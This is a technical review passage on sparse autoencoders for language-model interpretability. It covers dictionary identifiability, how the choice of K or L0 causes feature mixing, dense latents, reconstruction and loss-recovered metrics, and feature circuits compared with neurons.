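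Finding the directions as well as the strengths is harder. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, states that data determine a dictionary up to order and scale if the strengths are diverse enough and the directions meet a structural requirement such as the one on linear independence. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, prove that some or all of the original directions can be recovered despite noise even when the assumed dictionary is too large, as an SAE's may be.

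Schnass proved that a dictionary can be approximately recovered from inputs with up to the order of 1/μ² active entries, while earlier results allowed only the order of 1/μ. Her result is local. The true dictionary lies near a peak of her training objective, so a search that starts close enough can find it, but the result doesn't guarantee this for a random start. She also assumes that strengths have random signs and that every combination of features is equally likely. *Local identifiability of l₁-minimization dictionary learning* (2015) shows that 1/μ² is the best possible order for exact local recovery when there are as many directions as dimensions. This is only a conjecture for larger dictionaries, including those of nearly all SAEs.

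Theorems about SAEs themselves also need strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost every input has at most one, and when no two feature directions have a positive cosine. A token like "Canada", which has several features at once, doesn't fit the first condition. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows more features than dimensions and several features per input, up to a fixed maximum, but it requires at least as many data points as features, along with other conditions on how features occur in the data. Shi and colleagues warn that another identifiability theorem assumes equal numbers of latents and dimensions, which excludes superposition.

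### Do two training runs agree?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that researchers can measure the recovery of true features only in synthetic data. Nelson and colleagues therefore test only whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data end up with nearly the same directions and the same active latents. Agreement wouldn't prove that the latents are the model's features, but if the two SAEs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

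Nelson and colleagues prove that even sparse autoencoders with identical dictionaries can encode the same activation differently. To illustrate their construction with K = 2, suppose four latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, and it is also the third plus the fourth. Both codes use two latents and have zero error, so neither L0 nor reconstruction error distinguishes them.

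They also prove that two runs will nearly agree under these assumptions:

- Both SAEs have a low reconstruction error on essentially every input.
- Latents that fire on the same input, or on either of any two inputs, have nearly perpendicular directions as a group.
- Latents occur in varied combinations, and no two always fire together.
- The strengths of the active latents vary in enough independent ways.

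The assumption about varied combinations excludes cases like the knight and the horse. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak, and replaced it.

Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 latents, 768 dimensions and K = 40. For random directions in that setting, the Donoho–Elad guarantee holds only up to a K of about 3. On synthetic data with random directions, only 11% of the latents active in either of two ordinary Top-K runs were active in both. The researchers then allowed negative values, penalized directions that weren't close to perpendicular and gave the encoder five steps instead of one. Agreement rose to 99.7%, so consistent codes are possible far beyond the range of that guarantee.

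The results were weaker on real activations. On Pythia-160M, ordinary Top-K runs agreed on 40% of active latents. Allowing negative values, with no other change, raised agreement to 63%, but making all three changes lowered it to 38%, even though that version had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process is now the main obstacle.

These results don't justify making K as small as possible. The bounds apply to the number of directions an activation contains, and lowering K doesn't change that number. If an activation is a sum of 34 features, setting K = 4 doesn't bring it within the Donoho–Elad bound, because four of those features can't reproduce it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that an L0 below the true value rewards the SAE for mixing features.

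## What goes wrong when too few or too many latents fire

### Too few: two synthetic experiments

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of a wrong L0 on their two synthetic models. The smaller model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

A BatchTopK SAE trained at the true L0 of 2 recovered all five features. A second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started training with its weights already set to the correct solution, so any mixing would have to come from the training objective and not from training getting stuck in a poor solution. Training moved the weights away from the correct solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0 but no components of one another.

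When the correlations were negative, the same latents gained a *negative* component of feature 0. The researchers suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" just because the two subjects rarely occur together. Stronger correlations caused more mixing, and a correlation of zero caused none. Mixing also increased as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features at all. The pattern was the same, though noisier, when the feature directions overlapped slightly, as they do in superposition.

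Of three SAEs trained on the larger model, which has 50 randomly correlated features, only the one with the true L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

Mixing matters for steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If one latent blends "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish", steering with it pushes the model towards a combination that no real token has. A negative component in a latent's direction may not correspond to any concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains why steering with SAEs has often given disappointing results, but they did not test this with steering experiments.

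### Why a tight limit rewards mixing

The simplest case in their proofs has two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with feature 2 on another 40%. The other 20% contain neither. The SAE has two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. It has no offsets, and its weights are *tied*, meaning that each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction.

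If the latents point along f₁ and f₂, the SAE reconstructs feature 1 perfectly when it occurs alone. When both features are present, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The table compares this with two other dictionaries.

| First latent | Second latent | Error on f₁ alone | Error on f₁ + f₂ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
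| f₁ | f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, scaled to length 1 | f₂ | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| f₁ | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the mixed solution from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof. Tilting the first latent towards f₂ makes it slightly wrong when feature 1 is alone but almost right when both features are present, which cuts the average error by more than half.

Their proof keeps the second latent at f₂, where it is useless because feature 2 never occurs alone. In the third row, the second latent can move too. One latent then handles feature 1 alone, the other handles the pair, and the error is zero. The best dictionary for this limit therefore stores the *combinations* that occur in the data instead of the features. No latent corresponds to feature 2, and the latent for feature 1 stays off whenever feature 2 is present. This second problem resembles feature absorption,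 which Chanin et al. (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, could not remove by varying an SAE's size or sparsity alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general result for any number of perpendicular features, again with tied weights and no offsets. It starts from the separated dictionary and tilts the latent for feature i by a small amount ε towards feature j. Let A be the event that latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j doesn't make the top K. The average error then changes with ε at the rate

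slope = −2 · P(A) · E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

P(A) is the share of inputs on which A happens, mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features, and E[mᵢmⱼ | A] is the average of their product on those inputs.

The formula follows from the error on feature j when A occurs. Without the tilt, this error is mⱼ², because nothing reconstructs the feature. The tilted latent adds about εmᵢ in the feature's direction, which lowers the error to (mⱼ − εmᵢ)², a reduction of about 2εmᵢmⱼ. On all other inputs where latent i fires, the tilt increases the error, but only in proportion to ε². If both strengths are 1 and ε is 0.01, the tilt reduces the error by about 0.02 on each input where A occurs and increases it by at most 0.0002 on each of the others. The tilt therefore lowers the total error even if A occurs on just 1% of the inputs where latent i fires, and a smaller tilt lowers it even if A is rarer.

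So the separated dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. In the 50-feature experiment, the latents for common features were the worst affected. The formula suggests this is because a latent that fires often has more opportunities to compensate for a missing feature.

However, the theorem does not establish that the true L0 is a safe value for K. It concerns Top-K, and A can occur whenever some input has more than K features, whereas the true L0 is only an average. If the features in the five-feature model were independent, 32% of inputs would have more than two features and 34% would have fewer. Training could then push a Top-K SAE with K = 2 to mix features even though K equals the true L0. BatchTopK largely avoids this problem because an input with four features can use four latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test Top-K separately. They expect it to behave like BatchTopK,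 but their theorem is a reason to doubt this.

### Why uncorrelated features stayed separate

The experiments don't quite match the theorem. For mixing to happen, the theorem only requires that features sometimes occur together, which independent features do. But the five-feature SAE showed no mixing at zero correlation.

The predicted and observed tilts also differ in sign. Strengths are positive, so the average of mᵢmⱼ is positive and a tilt towards feature j always reduces the error. In the experiment, though, negatively correlated features produced a tilt away from feature j. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the sign of E[mᵢmⱼ | A], but that average can't be negative.

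The likely explanation is the decoder offset, b_dec, which trained SAEs have and the proof omits. The offset is the same for every input, so it can supply the average amount of whatever the latents miss. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this in an SAE with a single latent, trained on two independent features of strength 1 that were present on 25% and 20% of inputs. The latent matched the first feature and contained none of the second, while the offset contained the second feature at its average strength across inputs, 0.2.

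Once the offset supplies the average amount of feature j that is missing, tilting latent i towards feature j helps only if the missing amount differs from that average when latent i fires. In an invented example, feature j is present in 20% of the inputs where latent j is off, at a strength of 0.5, which is too weak for latent j to fire. The average amount missing across those inputs is 0.1, which the offset supplies.

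| Relation between features i and j | How often j is present when latent i fires | Average amount missing | Supplied by the offset | Left for latent i to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 40% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

This matches the experiment in all three cases. It also explains why the latents for features 1 to 4, which are uncorrelated with one another, mixed only with feature 0. In general, with the offset at its best value, the slope becomes

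slope = −2 · P(latent j is off) · Cov(mⱼ, aᵢ | latent j is off)

Here mⱼ is zero when feature j is absent, and aᵢ is the value of latent i. The covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent.

BatchTopK's cut-off is nearly a fixed threshold in a large batch, so whether latent j fires hardly depends on feature i. With Top-K, only the k largest latents fire on each input, so feature j is left out mainly when stronger features are present. Feature i may be one of them, so the covariance can be positive even if the features are independent. In that case, an offset would reduce the mixing but not remove it.

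Training the five-feature SAE without an offset would test this explanation. If it is right, mixing should appear at zero correlation and should start out positive even for negatively correlated features. The question matters less in practice for language models, because Chanin and colleagues expect nearly every feature in them to be correlated with some others.

### Too few latents in the dictionary

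An SAE can also mix features because its dictionary is too small, even if L0 is high enough. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature hedging*. If only one latent is available for two correlated features, representing both imperfectly gives a lower squared error than representing one perfectly.

They trained single-latent SAEs with an L1 penalty on two features and changed how the features occurred together:

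- When feature 2 occurred only with feature 1, on 20% of its appearances, the latent contained a component of feature 2 about a quarter as large as its component of feature 1. A stronger penalty didn't help, because the mixing didn't make the latent fire on any more inputs.
- When feature 2 was present on 20% of inputs with feature 1 and 10% of inputs without it, the latent mixed them at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. In this case a mixed latent also responds to feature 2 alone, and the penalty discourages the extra firing.
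- When feature 2 was *less* common alongside feature 1, the latent gained a negative component of it. A stronger penalty again made no difference.

With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the second and third cases. Correlation therefore causes hedging only when features lack their own latents. This lack is probably normal in language models, since even very wide SAEs seem to miss some features.

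To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, then subtracted the movement within the space spanned by 64 random directions. To control for changes due to the extra training, they also trained a second copy of the SAE on the same text without adding latents.

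On Gemma-2-2b, SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer showed far more hedging than wider ones, but even SAEs with 65,536 latents showed some. In BatchTopK SAEs with L0 values from about 5 to 200 active latents, only very low L0 increased hedging, and the increase was small compared with the effect of width.

This result doesn't contradict the claim that a low L0 ruins an SAE, because the measure only detects features that had no latent until the researchers added one. The result shows that width causes most mixing of this kind, but it doesn't rule out substantial mixing from a low L0. In the five-feature experiment, each feature already had a latent and the SAE mixed them anyway, so adding latents might not have revealed the problem.

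The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the model with 50 features. An SAE of this width reduces the error most by tracking the 25 most common features. On average, 7.6 of those are present per input, compared with 11 of all 50. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, although they still contained parts of the 25 features without latents. A higher L0 made this mixing worse.

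The best L0 thus depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so an L0 that works for a dictionary of 16,000 latents may be too low for one of 65,000 trained on the same activations. This fits *SynthSAEBench*, where SAEs with fewer latents than features also did well at an L0 below the true L0.

### Too many active latents

If K sets L0 too high, a mixed dictionary can have the same error as the separated one, so training does not favor the separated one. This differs from setting K too low, which gives the mixed dictionary a lower error.

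If two perpendicular features never occur together, one active latent per input is enough, because latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct every input exactly. Latents along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) each mix one feature with a negative amount of the other. With K = 2 active latents, this mixed dictionary also has zero error, since feature 1 is 1.04 times the first latent plus 0.21 times the second, but both latents fire on every input that contains either feature. With K = 1, only one of them can fire, and the error is about 0.04. A limit of one active latent therefore excludes the mixed dictionary, while a limit of two allows it. The same is true if any number between 0 and 1 replaces the 0.2.

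Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call such results degenerate solutions. Their proofs cover only an L0 that is too low, but a tie between dictionaries plausibly explains why many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while none were at an L0 of 5. When dictionaries tie, training may still find the correct direction for some latents, even though the objective doesn't require it.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a much steeper decline with Top-K SAEs. He trained a small network to store 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature present on 5% of inputs. The network kept the 22 most important features and dropped the rest. He then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with that of some latent. He averaged the results over three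 runs.

| K | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

Someone who chose K by reconstruction would pick 13, the setting that recovers the fewest features. SAEs with an L1 penalty showed a similar trend, recovering 77% of features at an L0 of 4.4 and 15% at 14.7.

However, the experiment is an extreme case. Activations in eight dimensions can nearly always be rebuilt exactly from eight of 128 varied directions, so a K of 9 or 13 hardly limits the SAE. Even K = 6 is three quarters of the number of dimensions, which would be more than 1,700 active latents in Gemma 2 2B. An input contains only about 1.1 of the 22 features on average, yet K = 4 gave perfect recovery, so exceeding the true L0 did no visible harm until K was several times too high.

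The exact percentages are also unreliable. Bal later repeated the work with a single run and stricter control over numerical settings, and the SAE with K = 13 recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82% instead of 11%. He attributes the change to training converging on different weights, but the recovery rate had varied far less across the original three runs (a standard deviation of 6 percentage points). The SAE with K = 4 again recovered all 22 features, so it still did better than the one with K = 13, but by a much smaller margin.

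Bal also checked whether the best-matching latent fires when its feature is present. In the first K = 13 SAE, 17 of the 22 matching latents never did. In his abstract he reports this as 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 test, but 77% is the share of all 22 matches, and he identifies only one of the 17 as having passed. With K = 4, two latents failed to fire despite cosines above 0.999. In the repeated run, he traced the failures at K = 4 to pairs of features with opposite directions. When the matching ignores sign, one latent matches both features in a pair but can fire for only one. Another latent may well have represented the other feature, since the SAE's total error was small. So a matching direction is weak evidence that a latent detects the feature.

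### Too low and too high at once

In a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to look for indirect signs of mixing. They projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b onto every decoder direction of BatchTopK SAEs trained on that layer. Most features are absent from any given input, so a latent that represents only one feature should usually have a projection near zero. A latent that mixes many features will often have a larger projection, positive or negative. The more mixing there is, the wider a histogram of all the projections should be.

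| L0 | Histogram of projections |
|---|---|
| 10 | Wide |
| 200 | Much narrower |
| 750 | Narrower still around zero, but with a large hump above 10 |
| 2,000 | Wide |

The histograms at L0s of 10, 200 and 2,000 fit the synthetic results, with latents mixing features more at 10 and 2,000 than at 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents have become cleaner while others have begun to mix features. If so, the same L0 could be too low for some latents and too high for others.

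A single threshold could easily have that effect. Suppose one latent's feature usually produces values around 10, and interference from other features produces values up to 3. A second latent's feature produces values around 2, with interference up to 0.5. To detect both features without false positives, a shared threshold would have to be above 3 and below 2, which is impossible. Raising L0 lowers the threshold, which helps the second latent detect its feature but makes the first fire on interference.

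The histograms are only suggestive. A narrow histogram is consistent with separate features but doesn't show that the SAE has found them, because a dictionary of random directions would also produce one. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has a small projection on almost any input. The hump is also ambiguous, since latents that respond strongly to real but very common features would produce large positive projections too.

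JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, somewhat support the explanation. At low L0 they did about as badly as BatchTopK on sparse probing, but at high L0 they did much better, and the similarity between their decoder directions rose much less. Separate thresholds can't help much when too few latents are active in total, but when L0 is high they let one latent fire easily while another fires only on strong inputs.

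The trained weights are consistent with this. As L0 rose, the JumpReLU thresholds became more varied, as expected if each latent learns its own cut-off. The average threshold also rose, which is surprising because a higher threshold on its own makes a latent fire less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think this may compensate for a rise in the encoder offsets, which push latents towards firing. In BatchTopK SAEs, the shared threshold fell as L0 rose, and the encoder offsets varied much more between latents. The offsets may have served as an imperfect substitute for separate thresholds.

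However, the two designs differ in more than the number of thresholds. JumpReLU training uses a sparsity penalty and adjusts the thresholds by gradient descent along with the other weights, whereas BatchTopK's threshold receives no gradient. Any of these differences could account for the better results at high L0. Testing a BatchTopK SAE with a separate threshold for each latent, or a JumpReLU SAE with a single shared threshold, would help show which differences matter.

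### Latents that fire very often

Many SAEs contain *dense* latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. These can look like a sign that L0 is too high, because a latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens seems unlikely to represent anything specific. Some researchers have added penalties to remove dense latents.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents are a product of training or reflect structure in the model's activations. They defined a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the activations the directions that its dense latents span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before.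 The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't take negative values, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens were paired this way, and Sun and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2 and in both Top-K and JumpReLU SAEs.

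They could identify what some of the dense latents track:

- Position latents follow how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text.
- Meaningful-word latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- Context-binding latents seem to follow whichever topic is current, so the same latent can stand for different ideas in different texts.
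- Alphabet latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a certain letter. They made up 20% of the dense latents in layer 25.
- Nullspace latents lie in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Some of them instead affect how confident the model's prediction is.
- One pair of latents mostly reproduces the direction in which the activations vary most. Changing L0 or the dictionary width neither removed such latents nor added many more.

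Some information, such as a token's position, is relevant to almost every prediction, so a feature for it should be active almost all the time. Dense latents therefore don't show that an SAE's L0 is too high.

Dense latents do take up some of the active latents available for each token. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 to L0, so 50 of them would account for an average of 15 active latents per token. In an SAE with K = 20, that would leave an average of five for everything else, while at K = 200 it would hardly matter. If dense features are real, they raise the true L0, and an SAE with a small K has fewer active latents left for the rare, specific features that people usually want to find.

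Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even when dense latents carry real information, individual latents may not match individual features, because dense latents are so often active together that many different sets of directions would reconstruct that information equally well. A dense feature and a mixture can't be told apart by firing rate, so distinguishing them requires evidence about what each latent does.

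## Measuring how much of the model's computation the latents explain

Latents that each stand for one feature can still leave out much of what a model does. To check for this, researchers compare the SAE's reconstruction of an activation with the original, or put the reconstruction into the model and see whether the model's predictions get worse. They also pick one behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and test whether a few latents are enough to produce it. An SAE can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and the tests don't all favour the same K.

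### Squared error and variance explained

A raw squared error means little by itself because it depends on the scale of the activations. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of a trivial guess, which is that every activation equals the average activation, x̄. One minus this ratio is the *variance explained*:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

If the trivial guess has an average error of 50 and the SAE has an average error of 10, the SAE explains 80% of the variance.

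For Top-K SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this ratio from K and the number of latents, n:

ratio = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln K ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second depends only on K. Putting in some values gives the following:

| K | Variance explained with 32,768 latents | Limit as the dictionary grows |
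|---|---|---|
| 32 | 53% | 80% |
| 128 | 61% | 82% |
| 512 | 67% | 84% |

Raising K sixteenfold adds 14 percentage points at this width. The last column extrapolates far beyond the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained, and it can't hold for an infinitely wide SAE, which could reconstruct everything. They suggest that some of the remaining error could be noise without structure an SAE could learn. They also warn against comparing errors between dictionaries of different sizes, because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach.

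More basically, variance explained weights each part of an activation by its size, regardless of how the model uses it. Suppose 99% of the variance lies along a direction that hardly affects the next token, and the other 1% along a direction that determines whether a verb is singular or plural. An SAE that reconstructs only the first direction explains 99% of the variance, but a model running on its reconstructions can no longer make verbs agree with their subjects.

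### Loss recovered

To test whether the error matters to the model, researchers replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then measure the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual score is *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

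Here L_original is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and L_ablated is the loss when the activation is deleted, usually by setting it to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and a score of 0 means it is no better than deleting the activation.

Setting an activation to zero can damage the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the SAE raises it to 2.2. If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 12, the SAE scores (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2), or 98%. If a less damaging baseline raises the loss only to 4, the same SAE scores 90%.

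Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on GPT-4 with zero as the baseline. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was only as good as they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer to report the compute comparison because it measures how much worse the model has become.

Karvonen and colleagues encountered the baseline problem when they compared SAEs for a trained language model with SAEs for the same model before training. They measured how far each reconstruction shifted the predicted probabilities, relative to the shift from deleting the activation. The SAEs for the trained model had better relative scores, although their reconstructions shifted the predictions further in absolute terms.

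Loss recovered generally improves with L0. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B at L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Below an L0 of 100, the SAE designs scored clearly differently, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most designs scored about the same.

SAEs with lower squared error usually harm the model's predictions less. But on GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that Top-K SAEs harmed predictions less than other designs when all had the same squared error and an L0 of 128. So two SAEs can have the same L0 and explain the same share of the variance while one preserves more of what the model uses to make predictions.

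Neither measure requires anyone to understand the latents. To test how well the latents can be understood, Gao and colleagues had a program describe each latent of their GPT-2 Small SAEs with short token patterns. They then ran the model with latent values predicted from these patterns instead of the real ones. In the best case, the model did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, but it lost most of what the real latent values had preserved.

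Larger and sparser SAEs did best on this test, whereas raising L0 improves ordinary loss recovered. A trainer therefore has a reason to lower K if the goal is to replace the latents with simple descriptions, but to raise it if the goal is to keep the model working. The patterns are very simple, though, and richer descriptions might favour a different K.

### The plot of sparsity against reconstruction

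Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually compare it with others by plotting squared error or loss recovered against L0. If one design has a lower error at every L0, readers usually conclude that it is better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a synthetic model of 50 features, with a true L0 of 11, to show how this can go wrong. They built an SAE by hand whose latents matched the true features exactly, and let it use an average of only five latents per input. Its squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88. An SAE they trained at the same L0, in which every latent mixed several features, had an error of 2.73. A researcher relying on the plot would therefore throw away the correct dictionary and keep the mixed one. Trained SAEs had the lower error throughout the range below the true L0.

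The comparison is slightly unfair to the correct dictionary because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set its offset, b_dec, to zero, while the trained SAE's offset could supply the average of whatever its latents missed. If feature strengths are close to 1, a rough calculation suggests that the best offset would lower the correct dictionary's error of 4.88 by about 1 at most. The mixed dictionary's error would still be much lower.

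Similar evidence comes from a real model, where the correct dictionary is unknown. Karvonen and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once so that the smaller ones have to capture general concepts. These did worse than Top-K and BatchTopK on the usual plot. But at L0 values from 40 to 200, they did best on five of the eight measures in *SAEBench*, mainly those that test whether latents detect and separate known concepts.

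Reconstruction still matters, because no latent can account for what an SAE leaves in its error. A large error therefore limits how much anyone can explain with that SAE, even if its dictionary is correct. With only five active latents, the correct dictionary omits more than half of the features in a typical input, and its error of 4.88 reflects this. The plot correctly shows that this SAE misses a lot, but is misleading about which dictionary has better latents. The remedy is to allow more active latents rather than switch to the mixed dictionary, since with enough of them the correct dictionary reconstructs the synthetic data almost perfectly.

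In a real model, this remedy is harder to apply because the true L0 is unknown. If two designs have different errors at an L0 of 20, the plot doesn't show whether the one with the lower error found better features or mixed features more effectively.

### What one latent does to the output

All the measures so far treat the reconstruction as a whole. Gao and colleagues also looked at latents one at a time, using a measure that they call *ablation sparsity*. They reasoned that if a model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should affect only a few of the possible next tokens. The measurement works as follows:

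1. Delete one active latent from the activation and run the rest of the model.
2. Record how much the score for every token in the vocabulary changes, at the current position and later ones, 16 positions in all.
3. At each position, subtract the median change, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.
4. Put all the changes, d₁, d₂ and so on, into one list and compute (|d₁| + |d₂| + …)² / (d₁² + d₂² + …).
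5. Divide by the length of the list.

The formula in step 4 gives an effective number of affected tokens. If four scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change, it gives 4. If one of the four changes far more than the others, it gives a number closer to 1.

On GPT-2 Small, deleting a latent affected 10–14% of the list by this measure, compared with 60% for deleting a single entry of the activation. Latents had sparser effects in SAEs trained with a larger K, until the trend reversed at K = 512, which is close to the activation's 768 dimensions. The trend is possibly because training with a small K favors latents that mix several features, and such a latent would affect the tokens related to each feature. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

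The effects are sparse only by comparison. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the list has about 800,000 entries, and 10% of that is about 80,000 effective entries. A broad effect isn't necessarily a fault. The alphabet latents that Sun and colleagues found affect many tokens, but they seem to reflect something the model computes. Having fewer effective entries is therefore only weak evidence that a latent is better.

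### Circuits built from latents

To explain a behaviour, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of the model's parts that produces the behaviour largely on its own. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M. The main test was subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should give a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and to "have" than to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

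They trained SAEs at every layer on three kinds of activation: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total that both add to. They treated the SAE's error, x − x̂, as another part of the model, so the latents and errors together reproduce the model exactly. Any latent or error can belong to the circuit.

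To choose the parts, Marks and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each latent and each error, they estimated how much the model's preference between the singular and plural verb forms would change if that part took its value from the other sentence. They kept the parts with the largest estimated effects and set everything else to its average value.

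Let m be the strength of the model's preference for the correct verb form. The *faithfulness* of a circuit C is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the preference when only the circuit works normally, m(M) is the preference of the full model, and m(∅) is the preference when every part has its average value. *Completeness* uses the same formula but replaces m(C) with the preference when everything *except* the circuit works normally. An ideal circuit, as *RelP* (2025) puts it, has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. The name is confusing, because a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

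Suppose the full model's preference is 4 and the preference with everything averaged is 0. If the circuit alone gives 3.2, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the rest of the model gives 0.4, the circuit's completeness score is 0.1. The completeness score matters because a model may have two separate ways to choose the verb. A circuit that contains only one of them could have a faithfulness near 1, but the rest of the model would still choose the right verb, so the circuit's completeness score would also be near 1.

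Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's preference, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Deleting a few parts of the latent circuit destroyed the behaviour, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be deleted for the same effect.

These counts make the SAEs look better than they are, because each error counts as a single part although it is a list of numbers that nobody has interpreted. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and tested circuits without errors. Removing the errors in the residual stream badly disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that any circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The errors made up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, so reconstruction can limit explanation in practice even when the unexplained share is small, because that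 share can contain information that a behaviour depends on.

A circuit small enough for a person to read may explain little of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues studied by hand an 86-part circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They described a plausible method, in which the model detects the subject's number and carries it to the end of the clause, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

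Newer results also change the comparison with neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the agreement test on the larger Llama 3.1 8B. They point out that earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP's *output* as neurons. They instead used the values inside the MLP, just before its last set of weights combines them. A nonlinear function acts on each of these values separately, which encourages features to align with them. Switching to these values by itself made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

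SAE latents still had a modest lead, which disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each part's effect. The usual method averages gradients over several steps between the two sentences, and these gradients can be noisy in a deep model. The replacement, RelP, needs only one backward pass through a simplified version of the model in which the nonlinear steps behave as fixed multipliers. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model, so the simplification affected only which neurons they chose.

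A small, faithful circuit doesn't show that an SAE has found better units than the model's own neurons. Neurons also have no reconstruction error and don't require choosing K. The case for SAEs therefore depends more on whether people can understand the latents. Human raters in the study by Marks and colleagues found latents easier to interpret than neurons, but the comparison left out neurons inside the MLP. Karvonen and colleagues included MLP neurons when they tested automated explanations on Gemma models, and the SAE latents scored clearly higher.

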